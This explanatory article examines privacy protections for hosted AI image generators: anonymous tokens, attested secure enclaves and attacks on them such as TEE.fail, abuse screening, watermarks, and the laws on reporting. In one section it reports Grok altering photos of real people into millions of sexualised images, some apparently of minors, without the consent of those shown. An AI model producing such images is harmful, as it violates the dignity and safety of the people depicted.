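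| Spend | Later, without logging in, the app presents the serial number and 18. The server turns the serial number into 4 and checks | $4^3 = 64$, remainder 18 |

The server handled 12 and 3 when the customer logged in, and 4 and 18 when somebody spent the token. It cannot link the two pairs without the disguise. If another customer's serial number had become 2, a disguise of 10 would also have produced 12. The server can still check that the token is genuine, because only someone with the server's secret number could have produced the 18, and it rejects any serial number that has been used before. Real systems use enormous numbers, because anyone could work out the secret from numbers this small.

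A dishonest server could try to make one customer's tokens identifiable by using a different secret number for her. Kagi's scheme guards against this with a proof that lets the user's software check the server's calculation. According to Kagi, the protection holds even against a malicious server, as long as the user's software is correct.

In the Draw Things version, the app uses the customer's login to collect a pass, and the company counts how many it issues. The app then swaps the undisguised pass for an approval, which it sends to the graphics servers with the request. Only paying customers can use the system, and after 500 passes in a day the app goes back to the ordinary login. A shield icon shows when the protection is on, and a customer who doesn't notice it has disappeared might send the next prompt under her own account.

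Paying for Draw Things reveals little to the company. According to its privacy policy, customers sign in through Apple, which gives Draw Things an identifier instead of the customer's name or email address. Apple also processes the payment, and Draw Things keeps a transaction number. Apple could presumably match these records to a person if a court ordered it to.

Unlinkable tokens would also make it harder for the company to answer a police request for the names of everyone who typed a certain prompt. The company could list its subscribers, but the tokens would not show which of them had typed it.

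### What can still link the requests

Draw Things says that even someone with full access to its servers cannot connect a picture to a customer, and that "anonymity is guaranteed". The tokens do not identify the customer, but other parts of the request can.

The network address is the most obvious clue linking a pass to an account. If an address logs in to collect a pass and uses one a second later, the operator can connect the two without breaking any cryptography. Kagi warns its users about this and recommends leaving time between the two steps or hiding the address with Tor, a network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers.

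*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls account logins "not appropriate" when one company checks the customer, issues the tokens and provides the service, as both Kagi and Draw Things do. This is because the company could end up linking the customer's account to the requests made with the tokens. The document also says that collecting and using tokens must be separated in time or by an anonymising service.

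Kagi's software collects tokens in batches, up to 2,000 a month, well before the user needs them. Each month's tokens all expire at the same moment, so the expiry date doesn't identify individual users. Draw Things describes its passes as a step in making a request, and neither its announcement nor its privacy policy specifies whether the app collects them in advance or hides the customer's network address. If it does neither, an operator that kept logs could match many requests to customers by address and time alone.

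A relay run by another company would help hide the user's address from the image service. Cloudflare offers one that forwards requests only the image service can decrypt. Cloudflare sees the device's address, the time and the service's name, while the service sees the request arriving from Cloudflare. Neither company has both the address and the contents of the request unless they pool their records, so the user must trust them not to, as with CipherDM's three servers.

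Anonymity also depends on the number of other customers. A token shows that a request came from someone who holds tokens, but Davidson and colleagues point out that this provides little anonymity if only two people hold them. Personal settings divide customers into smaller groups. Kagi estimated that among 1,000 users, only about one would have the tenth most common language setting, so it turned off saved preferences for anonymous searches.

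Image requests contain many more settings than searches do, such as the model, the picture size and the number of steps. Draw Things customers can also upload LoRA files, small add-ons that teach a model a particular style or face. According to its privacy policy, the company stores these files and deletes them when the customer deletes her account, so it must be able to tell whose they are. A request that uses a file only one customer has uploaded could identify her, even if the token hides her account. This follows from the policy, but the company may have a safeguard that it does not describe.

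The prompts themselves can also identify an anonymous user. An operator with old prompts from logged-in sessions could compare them with the anonymous ones, as Lepipas and colleagues did with DiffusionDB. It wouldn't need a classifier to link twenty requests to correct the same hospital portrait, or to recognise a face that a logged-in customer had already sent. Once it has grouped a customer's anonymous requests, a single request containing her name identifies her as the sender of them all.

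Keeping no records would remove most of these links. Draw Things says its servers handle requests only in temporary memory and run the same software it publishes for public inspection. Customers cannot check either claim from their phones. In its announcement, the company lists hardware attestation, in which a chip reports what software a server is running, as one way to prove such claims. It describes Privacy Pass as a first step.

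## Can secure hardware keep the operator out?

Secure hardware could let a customer's phone check promises like those of Draw Things before sending anything. The image model runs inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer designed to hide its memory even from the machine's owner. The prompt is readable inside the enclave, so the model can run at close to its usual speed, whereas homomorphic encryption would take thousands of times as long.

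Apple's image generator has worked roughly this way since 2026. Its users still have to trust whoever made the chips and wrote the software. In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to get past several secure-hardware protections.

### One request through Apple's servers

Apple's technical overview of its secured servers, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the basic design. Suppose the woman asks Image Playground for her hospital portrait.

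1. Her phone logs in to an identity server and collects a pass. It then trades the pass for a batch of one-time tokens, going through a relay that hides its network address.
2. The phone asks for some servers. A load balancer, which spreads work across machines, offers a few that are likely to be free.
3. The phone checks each server's attestation, a signed hardware report on the software that the server is running. It drops any server whose software is missing from a public log.
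4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the remaining servers can read it, and sends it through the relay with a one-time token.
5. One server decrypts the request, generates the picture and sends it back encrypted. It then deletes the request.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a set of slides by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) from an independent study of the system, describes the tokens. The tokens use the same kind of disguise as Kagi's, so the identity server knows the customer but cannot recognise her tokens later. Another company runs the relay, so Apple cannot match logins to requests by network address.

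Apple's load balancers still have access to some information about each request, because they have to route it to the right model. This information presumably reveals that someone requested an image and when.

The phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, which limits the damage if an attacker takes over one of them. If Apple had 1,000 servers and a phone chose ten for each request (both numbers are hypothetical), one compromised server could decrypt 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. A woman who made 40 pictures would still have a 33% chance that the server could decrypt at least one, and a picture of her face would identify her.

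Apple also removed the tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running server, including remote login and general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave the machine. An ordinary service can leak data by accident, and Apple gives the example of a load balancer that records thousands of customers' requests during troubleshooting. Apple's own load balancer can't read the requests because it doesn't have the key. Each server also picks new encryption keys for its user data whenever it restarts, so user data saved before a restart can't be read afterwards.

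### What an attestation proves

Each secure chip holds a private key, $k$, which the manufacturer has certified. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, $H$, which changes completely if anybody alters a single character. The enclave also creates a public key, $P$, that other people can use to encrypt messages to it. In simplified form, the attestation is a signature over both:

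$$Q = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{software}),\; P\big)$$

The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved releases. If both checks pass, it encrypts the prompt with $P$. If the operator installs different software, the fingerprint changes and the phone sends nothing.

A service that uses NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) needs a second check, because the model runs on a separate chip. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes how a customer can confirm that the GPU's driver is an official NVIDIA release and see which firmware the GPU is running.

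A valid attestation does not show that the software protects users' privacy or is free of bugs. A program that saved every prompt to a marketing database could run in an enclave and pass the check, as long as its fingerprint was on the list.

Attestation may not show whose data center the machine is in. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that users cannot judge the risk of physical tampering without knowing this. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the industry's usual name for an enclave.) The paper suggests tying the attestation to the cloud provider through the processor's unique identifier, though this is awkward because manufacturers and providers handle attestation differently.

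### Why the software has to be public

When the operator also writes the software, an attestation by itself shows the user only that the operator is running its own code. Apple therefore publishes the fingerprint of every release in a log from which it can't remove entries unnoticed, and phones refuse to send data to a server whose fingerprint is missing. To run a version that copied one customer's prompts, Apple would have to list that version publicly.

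A fingerprint is only a short string of characters, so outsiders need the software itself to check what it does. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when it releases the relevant update, if that comes first. Until then, phones can send prompts to software that nobody outside the company has examined. A release that spied on people would leave permanent evidence, but outsiders might not discover the spying until weeks after it began.

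Apple also supplies a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac, and source code for some of the security-critical parts. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Most of the software is compiled, which makes it slow to read. Besides reading it, Dittmar and colleagues built their own chatbot on top of Apple's live service, which has no general chat feature.

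An early criticism, in *PCC* (2024) by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, was that a server could not forget users' data if Apple used it to train models. Apple says it does not train models on users' private data or interactions.

The system has grown since then. By July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Apple's security guide had pages on generating images, synthesising speech and analysing video from home cameras. It also described an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests in a conversation. This probably makes editing over several turns easier, but it complicates the promise that a server forgets everything after each reply. Image generation has its own page, and it isn't clear whether picture edits go through this agent.

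Another page describes private information retrieval, which fetches a record from an outside database without revealing which record. This would be useful for image services that look up reference material, because their queries would otherwise leave the protected servers in readable form. But it suits a fixed database better than the open web, and every added feature gives researchers more code to check.

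### Apple, Google and rented GPUs

Google announced a similar system, *Private AI Compute*, in November 2025. According to Google, phones connect through attestation and encryption to a sealed environment that runs Gemini models on the company's own chips, called TPUs. In its technical brief, Google says that administrators cannot get into the running software and that the machines resist physical attempts to extract data. When a job needs several machines, they check one another's attestations first.

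The most detailed outside evidence comes from a review that Google commissioned from NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, which spent 100 person-days on the project, 15 of them on a public summary. The review covered the overall architecture, the encryption, the TPU platform and safety modules within the system. It excluded the platform built on AMD processors and the phone apps. The second omission matters because a user's protection starts on the phone. NCC Group finished its technical work in September 2025, so the review does not cover software that Google has written since.

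Companies without their own chips can rent protected machines. On Google Cloud, a developer's app can check the server's attestation, encrypt the prompt for that server and receive the answer over the same encrypted channel. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google was previewing a version with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which cost less than the H100 chips that such services had relied on. DigiCert, a certificate company, can also check the attestation, so customers need not rely on Google's verification.

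| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Rented confidential GPUs on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main hardware** | Apple's chips; Intel and NVIDIA chips for its most capable model | Google's TPUs, AMD processors | Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs |
| **Who writes the software** | Apple | Google | The developer who rents the machine |
| **What outsiders can inspect** | Every release, within 90 days; some source code | Technical brief, commissioned review, open-source encryption library | Whatever the developer publishes |
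| **What the service keeps** | Nothing after the reply, apart from approved measurements | Google says it has no access to users' data | Depends on the developer |
| **Image generation, late 2026** | Yes | Not among the launch features | Possible, if the developer supplies a model |

Apple is the clearest example for images. The model behind Image Playground also edits photos and makes custom emoji, so uploaded pictures get the same protection as prompts. This diffusion model runs on Apple's own chips, not on the NVIDIA machines the company added in 2026.

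TechInformed reports that Google first used Private AI Compute for suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings. The terms described earlier cover pictures made in the ordinary Gemini app and let human reviewers read some chats, so Google can see those pictures.

If the woman used a portrait app on rented confidential GPUs, Google would only host it. The developer would decide what the software does with her photo, and the enclave would protect her from the developer only if the code were public and her phone checked that the enclave was running it. In principle, an app could run an open model such as FLUX.2 this way, because the hardware protects whatever program runs on it.

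### How much slower is it?

Published measurements cover language models only, and no comparable figures for diffusion models seem to exist.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared a server with and without protection on models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. (TDX is Intel's technology for sealing off a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one.) As the number of simultaneous users rose, the protected server handled 11.5% to 20.2% less work than the unprotected one. The larger model also reached its limit sooner.

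*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes software and configuration changes that remove most of the slowdown on newer chips. With these changes, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. A developer who rents such a machine without making them will probably lose more speed than necessary.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that a server that kept switching models had 45% to 70% higher throughput without protection. Protection therefore reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. They attribute the loss mainly to encrypting and decrypting the models while loading them onto the GPU.

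This suggests that image generation should suffer less than these worst cases. A diffusion model receives a short prompt and perhaps a photo, runs all its denoising steps in the GPU's own memory, and returns one picture. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture is about 3 megabytes uncompressed, while the 12 billion parameters of FLUX.1-dev take about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A service that keeps one model loaded therefore moves little data per picture, but a service that swaps models for different customers could lose a third of its capacity.

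Wu and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds of server time for an ordinary picture. Even a 20% loss of throughput would raise that to 1.4 seconds, so added computing time is a much weaker objection to enclaves than to any of the cryptographic systems.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attack uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. Unlike a stranger on the internet, the company that runs the data centre has both.

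The attack exploits a shortcut in how Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory. According to SC Media, the encryption is deterministic: it scrambles the same data the same way each time, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. The researchers extracted secret keys from both companies' enclave technologies, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

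A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen prompt, because anyone who has $k$ in the formula above can sign any fingerprint alongside a public key of their own. The woman's phone would then receive a validly signed report listing approved software, and would encrypt her photo to an ordinary machine that keeps everything. The researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical fingerprints, and Intel's system gave it the highest trust rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for blockchain researchers. They also showed that an operator can use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's protection and run an AI model with no enclave while appearing to use one.

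TEE.fail works on DDR5, the type of memory used with the latest enclaves. Two related attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and neither plans a fix. According to the forum post, Intel could not repair the memory encryption with a software update, so the weakness will probably last as long as the current chips. Schneier responds that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address.

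The disagreement arises because customers fear different attackers. A bank that rents a virtual machine mostly wants protection from other tenants and remote intruders, and Intel's position is reasonable for that purpose. It doesn't help someone who wants to hide a picture from the company that owns the data centre. ANSSI (2025), the French government's cybersecurity agency, similarly considers the technology a significant extra layer of defence but not secure enough against a hostile administrator making targeted, active attacks.

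Other flaws did not depend on the researchers' device. Google Cloud's release notes list one in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's equivalent technology that April. Google had already dealt with the AMD flaw when it announced it, but was still working on the Intel one.

In 2026, Apple moved some Private Cloud Compute work to Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop such attacks. Apple keeps a public ledger of all the Google machines in the system, so a key stolen from an unlisted machine should be useless. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must support the attestation. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer of 2026.

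These precautions should stop a thief with one stolen key. They are a less certain defence against Google, which runs the buildings and makes one of the security chips involved. Google would still need another vendor's key, but TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can extract such a key from an Intel processor.

Apple's image model avoids this particular problem because it runs on Apple's own chips, which TEE.fail did not target. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might get data out of a single server. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch and inspects the machine again on arrival. Much of the system's security therefore depends on guards and inspections as well as cryptography.

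### Which operators does it stop?

Enclaves protect best against curious employees. An engineer can't log in to Apple's servers to browse pictures or switch on extra logging during a fault. To get around this, she would have to get modified software past her colleagues and into the public log, or physically open a sealed machine. Careless employees are also less of a risk, because an open database like the one that exposed GenNomis's users would contain no pictures.

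An outside intruder faces similar obstacles but could look for a bug in the software that handles requests. Uploaded photos are a well-known means of attack, because a deliberately malformed file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Apple's guide describes decoding images in a separate process, isolated from the software that uses them.

Secure hardware protects well but not completely against a cloud host. The host can't read an enclave's memory by ordinary means, so a curious administrator at Google would learn little about an app's customers. The attacks of 2025 matter if the host as a whole is hostile, or if somebody can bribe a technician with access to the relevant rack.

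The hardest case is a company under a legal order. With no logs, the company would have no old prompts to hand over, or to preserve under an order like the one OpenAI received. To collect new prompts, a government would have to make the company change its software, and it is not clear that every court could order this. In 2016 a US magistrate ordered Apple to write software to help unlock a suspect's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the request after finding another way in, so no higher court settled the question.

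If Apple did comply, the altered server software would have to appear in the log. The order might forbid Apple to explain it, but researchers could still compare the new release with the old one. Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the attestations, so it could avoid the log by changing that software instead. An iPhone update that skipped the check would have to reach customers' devices, where researchers might notice it, particularly if Apple sent it to everyone.

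A chip maker could also be compelled to share access, because it holds the keys, according to a reader's comment quoted by InfoQ (2025). Apple makes the chips for its own servers, operates the servers and issues their certificates. In theory, it could certify a key held by an unsealed machine, which would then report the fingerprint of an approved release. The public log would not reveal this, because it records software, not hardware. Apple says that several of its teams cross-check each server before it receives a certificate and that an outside observer monitors the process, so users have to rely on those people to notice an unsealed machine.

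## Can a service block abuse without reading what users make?

Encryption and sealed hardware keep images away from curious employees, but also from the company's abuse checks. Operators now screen prompts, uploads and generated images for child sexual abuse material, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and fraud such as forged identity documents. OpenAI reports abuse material found in both uploads and written requests, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent 947 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), less than 1% of the number it sent two years later. Customer growth and better detection probably explain part of the increase, but a company that couldn't read its users' content would have sent almost none of these reports.

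Software can refuse a request without any employee learning what the user wanted, but reporting the user requires evidence, and usually someone has to look at it.

### Grok in early 2026

On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photos of real people with Grok. Users could ask Grok to remove someone's clothes or put them in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

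The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the results up to the 4.6 million images Grok made over about 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

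The figure for children is much less certain. The centre's table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, estimates 23,338 sexualised images of children from only 101 in the sample. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the centre also used AI software to help judge the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate study of 20,000 Grok images, found people in minimal clothing in 53% and people who looked 18 or younger in 2%.

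The company could read every prompt and see every picture, including these requests. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports under EU law never mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The case is therefore good evidence that being able to read prompts does not prevent abuse, and it provides little evidence that privacy protections cause it.

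Outside researchers could count the pictures because Grok posted them publicly, but nobody has comparable figures for pictures made in private chats. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in pictures after the January restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made content was still on the platform.

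### What the law requires

In the United States, a provider must report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of it, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258A*. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, and up to $1 million for a repeat offence, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. A provider must also preserve the reported material for a year.

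The same statute does not require companies to monitor users or search for such material. Lawyers often give a constitutional reason. If the government compelled the search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and throw out evidence it found without a warrant. An operator that cannot read its users' pictures therefore does not violate this law, because it never obtains the knowledge that would trigger a duty.

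Adult victims have a different remedy under the federal Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, it has required platforms that host users' posts to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This rule probably doesn't cover a private image generator with no public gallery.

British law puts more weight on prevention. Under the Online Safety Act, services where users share content must assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. Such cases can move slowly. Ofcom opened one against X over Grok on 12 January 2026, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October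 it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. In September Ofcom separately warned platforms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images.

A stand-alone image generator may fall outside the British Act. According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, the Act does not cover a chatbot that only lets users interact with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. An image model that searches the web while planning a picture might lose that exemption. Once a user posts an AI-made picture on a platform, the Act treats it like any other post.

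The EU's Digital Services Act rules out any general duty on platforms to monitor what users post, although very large ones like X must assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission is investigating X under that Act. Lawmakers have also added a ban to the AI Act, which applies from 2 December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems that make realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

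The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban applies even to a system not designed for such pictures, such as a general-purpose image generator, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The possible safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints.

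The first two don't require anyone to read prompts, because they are part of the model wherever it runs. But the safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" reduce the likelihood of abuse. A company that can't see what its users generate would have to demonstrate this in another way, most obviously by testing the model. The regulation allows for such testing where national law does.

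The ban also doesn't cover everything people objected to in the Grok case. It leaves out pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show explicit acts, so it would not cover many of the bikini edits or a portrait of a woman in a hospital gown. A service meant to make intimate pictures must have a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person shown. That probably means storing proof of identity alongside the pictures, which would have made the GenNomis leak much worse.

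The EU's rules for private messages are its most direct response to the conflict between scanning and encryption. A temporary law that let webmail and messaging companies voluntarily scan for child abuse material expired on 3 April 2026. Its replacement, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), allows scanning until April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies must publish their error rates, and a person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it. These rules do not cover image generators. The EU is still negotiating a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in 2022.

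### Why pictures need a person to check them

Hash matching, one of two ways that screening software works, turns a picture into a short digital signature and compares it with a database of signatures from verified abuse material. It rarely makes mistakes, but it can only find pictures that somebody has already catalogued. It can therefore check a user's uploads, but it can't recognize abuse in a picture the model has just made.

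New pictures need a classifier, a model that estimates whether a picture belongs to a forbidden category, and classifiers make more mistakes. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the 3 billion pictures people make each week with OpenAI's models were illegal, and that a classifier caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest (all three rates are hypothetical). Each week it would flag 28,500 illegal pictures and about 3 million innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged pictures would be illegal.

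At those rates, a service could refuse every flagged request and annoy a modest number of customers, but it could not responsibly report all those requests to the authorities. Either employees check the flagged pictures, exposing innocent customers' private images to strangers, or the service blocks requests without reporting them.

A classifier also cannot detect from an image whether the person shown has consented. The image would look the same whether the woman in the hospital portrait asked for a swimsuit picture of herself or a former boyfriend uploaded her photo and asked for one. A service could compare the photo with a verified picture of the account holder, but it would then have to collect their facial data.

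### Where the check could run

| Where the check runs | What the operator learns | What a mistake costs the user | Does a working system exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own readable servers | Everything | A refusal, a suspension, or a stranger looking at her picture | Yes, this is normal practice |
| User's device | Nothing, unless the app sends a report | A blocked picture, or an accusation made by her own phone | For warnings, yes; no major hosted image generator relies on it |
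| Enclave that releases only a verdict | A category, perhaps tied to an account | A refusal or suspension that nobody can review without her picture | In part |
| Encrypted computation | Nothing, or only a verdict | The same, plus errors from approximate arithmetic | Not for image services |
| After publication, on complaints | Only what people publish or report | Removal of a lawful picture | Yes |

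A service could have the user's phone check the prompt and photos before encrypting them, and the finished picture after decrypting it. Phones can run a useful classifier, which can be far smaller than the 1.6-billion-parameter image generators that phones ran in Hu and colleagues' tests. Apple's Communication Safety feature already does something similar for children's accounts. It detects nude photos on the device, blurs them and shows a warning, and Apple never learns that it did so.

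In 2021 Apple announced a plan to report abuse from the device. iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse material before uploading them to Apple's cloud, and Apple would learn about an account only after about 30 matches. It shelved the plan after security researchers protested, and abandoned it in 2022. Critics objected less to the error rate than to the precedent of a phone searching its owner's files, because a government could demand that Apple add other pictures to the list. An operator also has less control over software on a customer's phone than over its own servers, so it could not rely only on a check there.

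A service can run its abuse classifier in an enclave, the same sealed hardware that runs the image model. The classifier reads everything, but only its verdict can leave. Google's Private AI Compute has safety modules inside the protected system. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing follows the same principle for business customers, sending staff alerts that omit the content.

If the enclave refuses a request and notifies only the user, the operator learns nothing. But an alert to the operator that reads "sexual content, severity high" and includes an account number would reveal something intimate about a customer who may have done nothing wrong. It is unclear whether such an alert would amount to "actual knowledge" under the American statute, because nobody at the company would have seen the picture.

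If the company suspends a customer's account by mistake, she can prove the mistake on appeal only by showing the picture that the system was supposed to keep private. Users come to trust an enclave when outsiders can inspect its software, but child-safety organisations keep their signature databases confidential. An operator could publish the program and the number of signatures on the list, but the public would still have to trust whoever compiled the list.

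An enclave would make changes to the filter easier to notice than they are now. If the operator widened the filter to block political cartoons as well as child abuse material, for example, a new software fingerprint would appear in the public log, and someone might question the change.

With homomorphic encryption, the verdict of an abuse check is encrypted under the user's key, so the operator would have to ask the suspected user for the result. Secret sharing avoids this because the servers can jointly reveal only the verdict. In the two-digit arithmetic used earlier, three servers holding 58, 93 and 50 as shares of a verdict would add them to get 201, and the last two digits, 01, would mean "flagged". The picture would stay hidden unless two of the servers colluded.

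Screening an image under encryption should take much less computation than generating one, because a classifier runs once per image while a diffusion model runs many times. However, a service would want to encrypt screening only if it also encrypted generation, and no image service does. The approximate functions used in encrypted computation would also move some borderline scores across the classifier's threshold.

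The operator can read nothing in advance and act after publication, when somebody complains about a picture. Most large platforms have such a system. It does the least harm to people who keep their pictures to themselves, and it works fairly well against fraud, because a forged receipt does no damage until someone presents it.

Acting on complaints does much less for someone whose photo has been altered to undress her. She has to find the picture first, and by then other people may have copied it. Fontana and colleagues found that some of the targets on Grok are private individuals, who are less likely than celebrities to have staff looking out for them. Complaints also could not have kept up with 190 pictures a minute. The objection is stronger for child abuse material, since making or possessing it is a crime in many countries even if nobody publishes it.

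### Watermarks that name the account

An operator could make published pictures traceable without inspecting private ones by hiding the customer's account number in each picture. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose such a system in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*. The user types an ordinary description, and the service adds special words that encode her identifier in 48 bits. The researchers train the denoising network to turn those words into a faint pattern, which a decoder can later read from the picture. Trial users get a blurred preview instead, and unregistered users get a black rectangle.

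Shi and colleagues report that the mark survives common image processing. They worked with a Stable Diffusion-style U-Net, so current services would need their own version. Their threat model covers customers who want better pictures than they have paid for and outsiders who want to remove the mark, but not an operator that misuses the mark.

Forty-eight bits allow about 281 trillion identifiers, and how a company assigns them affects who gets blamed when one is misread. If a service numbered a billion accounts in order, a single misread bit would often produce another real customer's number. If it assigned the identifiers at random, a misread one would match a real account only about once in 280,000 times. A careful system would also add extra bits to detect errors.

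Even an accurate watermark makes published pictures traceable to an account. Every picture from one account carries the same number, so anyone with the decoder can tell that an anonymous political cartoon and a holiday portrait came from the same person, without knowing the name. Police could ask the operator for the name, and a thief who stole the decoder and the customer list could look it up. A watermark points to one account, whereas matching people by the style of their prompts, as Lepipas and colleagues did, yields only a probable author from a list of candidates. Watermarking would also undo the anonymity that Draw Things tries to give its customers.

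By contrast, the machine-readable marks that EU law requires can show that software made the picture without showing who asked for it. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and Jarovsky notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

As a compromise, the service could give each picture a fresh random number, keep the table that links numbers to accounts under separate control, and delete each entry after a fixed period. Pictures from one customer would no longer share a number, and the police could trace a recent one with a court order. But the operator would still hold the table, and a court could order it to preserve the entries, as one ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats.

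### The dispute over reporting

Child-safety organisations argue that reports lead investigators to real children. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Its *Generative AI* counts more than 145,000 reports of people using generative AI to engage with or alter an abuse file. An altered file can show a real child who has already been abused. Voluntary scanning has also helped to identify and rescue victims, according to the EU's messaging rules.

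Privacy advocates can answer with some of the same figures, which show that companies able to read everything still send many reports that are hard to use. More than 200,000 further reports mentioned AI but did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classed over 158,000 reported files as AI-made, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000 as such. Child-safety advocates can reply that this is a reason to improve the reports, and that an operator that cannot see content would send none.

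The EU's messaging rules themselves make the general case against scanning. They say that permanent, indiscriminate analysis of everybody's messages interferes with the right to confidentiality, and that victims also need confidential channels to reach a trusted adult or a lawyer. The same reasoning would cover a victim who draws what happened to her before she can talk about it. A filter might well flag her picture, and a report could bring the police to her.

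Supporters of screening reply that a messaging company carries what its customers made, while an image company makes the picture itself and can reasonably be expected not to make child abuse material. This seems right, but it justifies refusing requests more than reading or reporting them. Privacy is also a reason to screen. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes Grok's users making sexualised images from ordinary photos posted online, and the people in those photos lost control over how their faces were used.

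One possible compromise is an enclave that refuses requests silently and releases pictures for human review only after several serious flags on one account. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 and the threshold is five flags. If the errors were independent, a customer who made 1,000 innocent pictures would have about a 0.4% chance of a stranger looking at some of them. But the errors would not be independent, because some customers make the same kind of picture repeatedly. A swimwear designer, or a nurse illustrating a textbook on childhood skin diseases, could reach the threshold in an afternoon.
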